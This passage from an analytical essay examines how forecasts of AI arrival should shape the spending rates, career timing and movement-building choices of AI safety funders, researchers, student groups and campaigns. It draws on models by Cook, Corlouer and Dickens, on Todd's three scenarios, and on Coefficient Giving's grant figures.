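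A funder in this model can't make up for lost time by spending everything at the end. The amount of new research each year is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the budget produces only 1.23 times as much. Spending ten years' budget in one year would produce about twice as much research as an ordinary year (10^0.3), while spreading it over ten years would produce ten times as much. Even if the money tripled while it was being saved, spending it all in the last year would produce only 2.8 times an ordinary year's research. For influence, the exponent is 0.2, which makes last-minute spending even less effective.

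How hard it is to make AGI safe affected the best spending rate in different ways depending on the timeline:

| Median arrival date | Best annual rate if success is easy | Best annual rate if success is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 5% |

These are averages for 2022–2030. If the problem is hard, a funder with little time has to spend heavily at once, while one with plenty of time does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

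The results for money support the claim that spending too slowly is a worse mistake if AI comes soon. When success was moderately difficult, the best schedule improved on spending a constant 4% a year by 39% if the median date for AI's arrival was 2030, and by 12% if it was 2050. When success was hard and the median was 2050, the improvement was under 2%.

The precise rates deserve little weight, because the model has around 40 adjustable inputs and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he later allowed nearly all of them to vary at once, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards.

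Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it handles research by people outside the community. If outsiders would solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. One reader objected that real funders don't control all the money, so they have to consider how others will respond. If one donor spends early, another may decide to save, and the best schedule for the whole community would then be wrong for both of them.

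### A warning before AI arrives

Leaving work until later is most attractive if people will get a warning. Cook and Corlouer included an optional "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of what it has left. When the funder had six months' notice and could spend 10% of its money, it did 36% better than with no alarm. With a year's notice and 20%, it did 56% better.

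In the model, the promise of a warning led the funder to spend more beforehand rather than save. One assumption was that money buys very little research in the last few months, when only a handful of people inside the leading company would have the access they need. Doubling the budget at that stage would yield about 4% more. Earlier research and influence would also make the last-minute work more productive.

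The size of these gains is doubtful. A reader found that the value of spending after the alarm seemed to depend on whether the model measured money in dollars or millions of dollars, though the choice of unit shouldn't matter. Cook replied that the main results weren't affected because they assumed no alarm. He planned to change the formula in a later version.

There is also little reason to expect a warning as clear as the one in the model. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed was about as strong a signal as the public has had, but it didn't include a date.

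### Building a community before using it

A second version of Cook and Corlouer's model is closer to the choice between movement-building and direct work. The resource is a community's capacity, which includes its people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The community can let its capacity grow or use some of it up on direct work, which the authors call "crunching". In this version, direct work helps immediately but loses about 39% of its remaining value every year.

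The best plan was to use 5–10% of capacity a year if the median arrival date was 2030, and up to about 3% if it was 2040 or 2050. These rates are far lower than those for money, largely because of the assumption that capacity would grow 40% a year at first and eventually 20%. Few movements grow that fast for long, and waiting is worthwhile only while capacity grows faster than the hazard rate. Forethought estimates growth of 10–25% a year for effective altruism, and at that rate the best plan would use more of the community now.

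The model also overstates how much a community loses when its members do direct work. A researcher who spends a year on a project is still available afterwards, is usually better at research, and may have trained somebody else.

The forecasts that Cook and Corlouer assumed make it less strange that the heaviest crunching comes after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. In one forecast, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. The log-normal curve that fits those figures peaks around 2024, when AGI was still much more likely than not to be years away. In the forecast with a 2040 median, the peak is around 2027. Saving the greatest effort until after the peak therefore did not mean waiting until AGI had probably arrived. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving more weight to the next few years would raise early spending.

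Michael Dickens built a simpler model that also favours growth first. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Nobody knows how much research will be enough, and humanity goes extinct if there isn't enough when AGI arrives. With a median date for AGI around 2050, spending peaked at about 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, spending was 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. With a median a century away, the funder spent nothing for 50 years.

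Dickens's spending rates are lower than Cook and Corlouer's partly because the funder in his model wants money left over to spend after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft, the funder valued only survival and spent a much larger share each decade.

When asked how this would apply to people instead of money, Dickens tried an example in which a community has 1% of the labour it probably needs, capacity-building has a 20% annual return, and the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2050. Under the model, the best plan was to do only capacity-building until 2050, then spend about 30% of each decade's labour on direct research. He noted that people can save labour for later only by using it to recruit or to earn money, and he wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

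The example supports the same conclusion as Ord's 2014 essay and has the same weakness. A community that has 1% of what it needs and decades to grow should clearly focus on growing. But if the median AI timeline is 2030, it would have twenty fewer years to grow. At 20% growth a year, that would leave it about 38 times smaller, and it would have to do what it could with the resources it had.

### What a better forecast is worth

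If the best plan depends so much on timing, finding out when AI will arrive should be valuable. Cook extended the spending model to estimate this value. He compared a short-timelines forecast, with a median of 2027 and a 75% chance of arrival by 2030, with a medium one, with a median of 2039 and a 75% chance by 2060. He found the best spending plan for each forecast, then measured how well that plan did if the other forecast was correct.

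| Confident mistake | Success with the mistaken plan | Success with the right plan | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected medium timelines, but they are short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Expected short timelines, but they are medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's summary gives the gains as 40% and 20% and assigns the larger one to correcting the first mistake. But the worked figures and his analysis of them show a larger gain from correcting the second, being wrongly confident in short timelines. In the version for community capacity, correcting the first mistake gains 18% and correcting the second gains 45%.

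This counts against the option-value argument that preparing for short timelines is the safer error. In the model, that error loses more, especially for a community, because people who rush into direct work give up years of growth. But the comparison assumes that the funder never abandons the mistaken plan. A real funder who expected AI by 2027 would notice when it didn't arrive and change course, which would recover some of the loss. A funder who wrongly expected medium timelines might have no time to change course. Allowing funders to switch plans would therefore narrow the gap and might reverse it, though it couldn't restore growth that the community had already missed.

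Someone whose estimate moved by less than ten percentage points between the two forecasts gained little or nothing by changing plans, and even a move from 40% to 60% made little difference. Better forecasts mainly help people who are very confident and wrong.

Elmore reached a similar view without a model. She thinks people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game and they want the right answer, not because the answer would change what they do. Cook's results support her when changes in forecasts are small. When Kokotajlo moved one of his medians from late 2029 to mid-2028, few people already acting on his forecasts would have needed a new plan. But switching from Ord's forecast to the AI Futures Project's is a very large change, and someone who does so should probably change their plans.

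### Money since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's inputs are now largely out of date. In October 2022 they estimated that effective altruism's donors had about $32 billion, including $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, and that at least $4 billion would go to AI risk. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. In their model, halving the money for AI risk lowers the chance of success by about 31%. The Metaculus median forecast for general AI at the time was 2040, eighteen years away. By July 2026 it was October 2032, six years away.

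A new source of money has since appeared. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published in August 2026, says that many people with wealth tied up in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies have committed to donating it but haven't yet done so. In Cook and Corlouer's model, funders should spend faster when they are richer and when timelines are shorter.

MacAskill disagrees about the timing. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed the case for giving most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. They thought investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a hard deadline. According to Manifund, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give 5% of her current budget before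 the end of 2029, or about 1.5% a year. Manifund thought it should be 30–50%, or about 9–15% a year.

Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of all giving. Suppose her $1 billion would be half of this year's total. If she waits until it has grown tenfold, other donors' AI stock will have grown too, and her $10 billion might be 1% of a trillion dollars a year, so she would do more good by giving now. If returns diminished less steeply, with total good proportional to the square root of total giving, her donation would still do about 2.6 times as much good today. But if returns didn't diminish at all, waiting would be ten times better. MacAskill expects donors to be able to hire AIs that fully replace human workers, which would let them spend far more before returns fell. Manifund replied that this amounts to giving AIs hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment,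 at a time when people may have little influence left.

A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* attributed part of the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives would be far better than others, so he puts more weight on steering towards the best ones. Such steering may be easier once the intelligence explosion has begun. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has less reason to wait.

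The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. MacAskill thinks the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the critical time. Manifund thinks most ordinary giving already does this, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and funders need practice at choosing them. Manifund has an interest here, since it runs its own grantmaking programme and suggested, half-jokingly, that someone give it $100 million.

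Donors can therefore wait longer to give money than founders can wait to start the organisations that will spend it. If a new organisation takes two or three years to make a lasting contribution, a donor who wants to give it a large sum in 2030 needs its founders to start in 2027.

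## How the answer differs by person, project and portfolio

A first-year student and a senior official can agree on every forecast and still be right to make opposite choices. The official can influence decisions this year but may be out of office in three years, while the student has very little influence now but could be drafting laws or running a research team in ten.

### Todd's three scenarios

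In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three ways AI progress could go. His dates are for AGI, which here means roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can do on a computer, not for transformative AI.

In the first scenario, the leading AI companies are right about their own progress. They automate AI research within a couple of years, the automated researchers speed up progress, and AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks such as the supply of chips delay an automated AI researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, today's methods stop producing gains, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

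Todd gave more detail in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast released the same month. The second scenario might not include a sudden jump. If automated researchers can't speed up AI development much by themselves, faster progress would depend on building far more chips, which could take 3 to 10 years. Very powerful AI would then arrive by the end of the 2030s. He thought the third scenario looked increasingly unlikely, though a shortage of computing power could still bring it about.

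People who want everyone to act on the first scenario say it is the most dangerous and the least prepared for, and that anyone who turns out to be wrong can do something else later. Todd replied that someone starting college now might not have graduated by 2029. He guessed that a person who has spent ten years rising through government could do perhaps 10 or 100 times as much to help as a new graduate. Betting on the second scenario could be better for the student, despite some chance of being too late.

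Todd combined these arguments by imagining two curves, one for a person's ability to help, which rises over time, and one for the leverage of work on AI, which falls. Her best year is the one in which ability multiplied by leverage is highest, which is when her ability is growing by the same percentage as leverage is falling. Todd put it where the curves cross, which can't be quite right because the crossing point depends on the scale used to draw each curve. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on this detail, is that younger people should mostly aim at medium timelines, while established people, who have less room to grow, can focus on short ones.

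### Four people with the same forecast

The table gives rough judgements of what four people could do in each of Todd's scenarios.

| | AGI by about 2029 | Automated AI research in the early 2030s | A plateau lasting decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | Can campaign, or assist on a project | Could be a junior researcher or official | Could be running a department |
| Experienced researcher | Can do useful research at once | Could be leading a team she has trained | Today's specialism may be obsolete |
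| Senior official | Can shape policy while in office | May have left, but people she promoted could have her job | Agencies she set up may outlast her |
| Funder | Can expand existing organisations | Can also support organisations founded now | Can build whole fields, if the money lasts |

In ten years, AI may already have arrived and more people will be working on the problem, both of which reduce the value of a year of work done then relative to a year done today. If the field grows by 21% a year, the long-run rate of its technical side, and the good it does is proportional to the square root of its size, one more person's work will be worth only 39% as much in ten years. The later year's value relative to today's is this 39% multiplied by the probability that AI hasn't arrived by then and by the factor by which the person's ability has grown.

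| Ability to help after ten years | Hazard rate 0.045 | Hazard rate 0.173 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Twice as great | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 10 times as great | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 times as great | 25 | 6.8 |

At either hazard rate, a researcher whose abilities will double over the decade should do her most important work now. A student who can expect to become ten times as useful should prepare for later if she accepts the lower rate, which matches Ord's odds for the next five years. At the higher rate, which gives a four-year median, she should look for something useful to do now, because waiting would make sense only if she expected to become at least about 15 times as useful.

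The student's expected growth should account for the chance that she fails. If one in ten people who try to become an influential official succeeds, and that official can do 100 times as much as a new graduate, her expected growth is about tenfold. The table also leaves out the good she would do on the way up, since even a junior civil servant does some. Growth is a reason to prepare only if preparing causes it. A researcher who learns as much from a three-month project as from three months of classes should do the project.

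If the official will probably lose her post when the administration changes in January 2029, she could lose most of her influence years before transformative AI arrives. She should use that influence while she is still in office, perhaps partly to train officials who will stay.

The researcher can do near-term work and movement-building at the same time. The field is short of people who can supervise, so helping a nearly qualified junior finish a project could produce results within the year and leave the field with one more capable person.

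The funder's money may grow quickly, but it has no effect until somebody finds a good use for it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the largest funder in AI safety, and the head of its AI safety grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that staff time was the main limit on its impact. Coefficient Giving also wants organisations to have money now, because they need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. A funder therefore has good reasons to support slow work even if it expects AI fairly soon, which fits Forethought's advice that funders focus on dates closer to 2035.

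### Whether a year of training still pays

Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that people should time their careers around when they can do the most good, which may not be when AGI arrives. He expected the best opportunities to come just before and just after AGI, but said there might still be a lot to do 10 or 15 years afterwards if the transition is slow. He therefore thought everyone should plan at least five to ten years ahead.

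He estimates that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive pays for itself in roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even over a five-year horizon. That is slightly optimistic, because the lost year takes five years of more productive work to make up, or six years counting the training. To break even within five years of starting the training, the person would have to become 25% more productive.

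But she doesn't know she has exactly five years. With a constant hazard rate and a four-year median, postponing all her work by a year reduces its expected value by only 16%, because she may have much longer than the median. A lasting 19% gain would make up for that. So Todd's conclusion is about right, provided the gain is real and the skill stays useful.

### Student groups

In *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, Thorsteinson applies this kind of reasoning to a whole student group, favouring recruits who could be useful within two to three years. He wrote the piece in early 2025 after a workshop for organisers in Berkeley.

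He preferred small gatherings of capable people to large events, because he expected new members to be about as capable as the existing ones. He wanted organisers to approach professors as well as graduate students, for example by telling them about research funding or visiting them during office hours. He also suggested that students reply to government consultations, treating each reply as a research project on one to three narrow questions, perhaps supervised by a professor. This could influence a decision within months and would show students whether they liked policy work.

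Thorsteinson wanted organisers to protect their research time because they have often gone on to have the most impactful careers of anyone in these groups. They could run activities that help with their research, such as a reading group for papers they already wanted to read, so that the group takes much less time away from it.

One former organiser would probably have welcomed that advice. They had started an AI safety club in college and regretted much of the time it took, because it left less time to build skills and gain experience in direct work. They believed their direct work had done significantly more good than the club. This is useful evidence about one person, but people see the results of their own work more easily than those of a club, whose members may graduate and lose touch. Someone less suited to research would also have given up less by organising. The organiser advised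 others to put their own careers first if they could have an impact sooner that way.

Thorsteinson also had practical reasons for planning the succession. New students arrive every year, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group. He recommended choosing successors well in advance and giving them responsibility gradually, since they can't learn everything from documents.

His precaution of keeping groups running in case timelines were longer has proved sensible. He quoted a forecast from Kokotajlo that gave a 38% chance of AI able to replace nearly all remote workers arriving in 2025 or 2026, and a 12% chance of it arriving in 2027. It did not arrive in 2025 or 2026. An organiser who had let their group close in 2025 would have missed two intakes of students, including those who became interested after the AI incidents of 2026. With those two years ruled out, the same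 forecast gives a 19% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 39% chance of arrival after 2035.

The advice to favour graduate students is less secure. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now take five to nine months, which supports the objection that undergraduates may contribute sooner. But the estimate covers only the best participants, so the typical graduate student could still be ahead of the typical undergraduate. A selective group can avoid the question by giving applicants a short research task and admitting those who do it well, whatever degree they are taking.

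Groups also have to decide which movement to build. Some people in effective altruism have argued that an eighteen-year-old will usually need at least five years before contributing to AI safety. If an intelligence explosion is most likely in the next ten years, half of that time will have passed before the student can contribute. They see this as a reason to recruit students to effective altruism in general, because its members can move to another problem if AI takes decades.

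Todd once made a similar choice. In about 2016 he was urging people to work on AI, but he kept building effective altruism himself because it suited his skills and its members could change causes later. As timelines shortened, he moved to working directly on AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he almost wished he had followed his own advice earlier, since those who did are now often senior in the organisations and governments working on the problem. They had ten years to rise, though, and today's first-year students may not have that long.

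The five-year estimate also applies mainly to technical research. An eighteen-year-old can organise a petition or bring people to a protest this month.

### Public campaigns

A public campaign can take many years to win a law, but its volunteers can be useful on their first day. Calling a member of Congress takes a few minutes and no training. So campaigning is one of the few things a first-year student can do that might help if AI arrives by 2029.

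Some PauseAI supporters wanted to go viral online instead of organising in person. Elmore replied that the protests and the community around them are what make the group a real force, and that they attract attention online too. She is probably right on this narrow point. If the campaign has to stop in 2029, it will have kept most of the benefits of its first three years.

She claimed more broadly that new forecasts shouldn't change what a good campaign does, because asking for a pause makes sense whether the danger is two years away or ten.

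One reader who disagreed said they would find timelines very relevant in her position. A campaign needs to know how soon a warning shot might come, meaning an AI disaster small enough to survive but alarming enough to change minds. It also has to judge whether progress will be so gradual that the public gets used to it, and how quickly to use its money and people. Another reader pointed out that a lobbyist who expects transformative AI before January 2029 should specialise in persuading Republicans, while one who expects it later has more reason to learn to persuade Democrats, who have about an even chance of winning the next presidential election.

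These readers have the stronger argument about strategy. A campaign with $3 million could spend $1 million a year until the end of 2029 or $300,000 a year until 2036, and it can't choose between them just from knowing that it wants a pause. But small changes in a forecast rarely matter. One commenter on Elmore's side noted that a government would need the same policies whether a catastrophe is five years away or seven. Another thought the difference between two, five and twenty years mattered, but saw little use in finer distinctions. Elmore was mostly complaining about people who changed plans after every new model, and none of these readers' objections justifies doing that.

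People also disagree about when to ask for a pause. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that pushing too early could spoil the chance of getting a pause when it matters most, when AI is improving extremely fast. Elmore thought trying to time a campaign so cleverly was a mistake. She expected PauseAI to gain influence by using it, and thought a warning shot would help mainly if people had already heard of a pause and could see that it would have prevented the harm. Another commenter supported her by quoting the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote in 2022 that American presidents who get their bills through Congress gain influence instead of using it up.

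The comparison with presidents is only partly reassuring, because it only covers people who win. A campaign that asks for something for years and never gets it might lose influence. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably a warning shot, and within two months Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower progress. That fits Elmore's view that events can change what is politically possible. But the chief executive still opposes a pause, and nobody has shown that earlier protests influenced his call for slower progress.

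Thorsteinson was much more cautious about protests on campus. He suggested that student groups consider them only in a few situations, such as after a severe warning shot or as part of a national protest led by a respected organisation. Universities lean left, and he worried that student activism would make AI safety look like a left-wing cause and put off conservative politicians. Open Philanthropy also barred the groups it funded from lobbying and other political activity. A student who wants to campaign may therefore have to do it outside the group that trains researchers.

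### Hedging against early arrival and betting on it

People who disagree about how one person should spend her time may still agree about how a thousand people should divide the work, because the thousand don't all have to do the same thing. Qureshi summarised Todd's position as "not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline".

In his essay for Forethought, Ord described hedging as putting somewhat more of the total effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives soon. Betting on short timelines means concentrating on them so heavily that little is ready if AI takes longer.

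A simple model shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability that AI arrives early, and let *k* be how many times as much good the same effort does in that case. Suppose each doubling of the effort devoted to a scenario adds the same amount of good. The best share of effort to devote to early arrival is then

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

If early arrival has a 20% chance and *k* is 1, it should get 20% of the effort. If *k* is 2, the share rises to 33%, which is a hedge. Even with a 50% chance of early arrival and a *k* of 2, a third of the effort should still go to later scenarios. *k* shouldn't include neglect, because the model already makes effort more valuable where there is less of it.

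The model also shows why people should look at what others are doing before they choose. Suppose the right share for early arrival is 33%, but the community already devotes 80% of its effort there. One more person would do eight times as much good by preparing for a later arrival as for an early one, even though effort in general counts for twice as much in the early case. The difference is smaller in practice, because a lot of work helps in both cases. A good method for checking AI's research would be useful in 2028 and probably still in 2035.

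Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. When ministers hear that experts disagree, he expects many to pick whichever timeline they prefer. He suspects the AI safety community makes the opposite mistake and is probably underrating work that takes five or more years to produce results.

His claim about governments is easier to believe than his claim about the AI safety community. His evidence for the second claim was that he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but he admitted that "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work". Pleas are a poor guide to that portfolio, because people with urgent projects need to ask for help quickly, while someone halfway through a PhD or a civil service career has no reason to publish a plea.

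Another proposal, from the debate over whether to build effective altruism or AI safety groups, was to focus on both short and fairly long timelines and pay less attention to those in between. Effort has an unusually large effect if AI comes soon, and a movement has time to compound if it comes late. But "short" meant under ten years and "long" meant over thirty, so Todd's first two scenarios both count mostly as short. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the two ranges, which is a reason not to neglect the timelines in the middle.

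### How funders divide their money

Grants are the most visible part of the portfolio, but funders don't publish how much goes to movement-building and how much to direct work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders but doesn't separate the two. Its forecast for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2026 was about $1 billion, four times as much as for the next largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all its causes.

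Coefficient Giving's figures allow a rough estimate of the most it could have spent on movement-building. In September it published combined totals for technical safety, security and field-building. Six months earlier, Alexander Berger had given the amounts for technical safety alone in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million |
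| Technical safety alone | $46 million | $157 million |
| Difference | $122 million | $194 million |
| Difference as a share of the total | 73% | 55% |

If both documents define technical safety in the same way, at most 55% of the 2025 total went to field-building, compared with at most 73% the year before. The true shares were lower, since the money left after subtracting technical safety also covers security. Technical safety research grew faster, but the rest grew by 59%, so the figures aren't evidence that Coefficient was abandoning slow work. For 2026 there is only a combined figure. Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

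Even complete accounts would be hard to divide between research and movement-building. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced funding for a research organisation to expand both its research and its field-building. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Founding an organisation is movement-building, but Resolution's purpose is alignment research. To test Ord's suspicion, funders would have to record when they expect each grant to produce results, which matters more than whether they call it research or field-building.

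Coefficient organises its staff to hedge across timelines. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams each cover a subject and spread their work across timelines. The head of AI safety grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if timelines are long. That counts against Ord's suspicion, at least for the largest funder, though the funder is judging its own grants.

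Berger also makes a case for slow grants in his letter. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people in each cohort. Berger chose a successful example, and he disclosed that his wife now works at MATS, but the example shows how small a worthwhile project can look at the start.

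He said that every year his grantmakers must choose between giving more to organisations they already know and helping to create new ones, which takes much more staff time per dollar but can achieve more later. In March he was willing to let AI giving grow slowly in 2026 if that led to more growth afterwards. By September giving was on course to nearly triple, and Coefficient had also launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

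The source of the money adds a risk that isn't visible in the grants themselves. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspected that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a large part of their wealth tied to AI. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher.

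If so, the money is most likely to disappear when AI progress stalls, which is also when movements would have the most time to produce results. One person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter, because funding would be worth much less then. That may be true of emergency work, but a research field with twenty years ahead of it would still need money for salaries. Donors who want to be ready for Todd's third scenario could sell some of their AI shares now, or promise slow projects several years of funding while they can still afford it.
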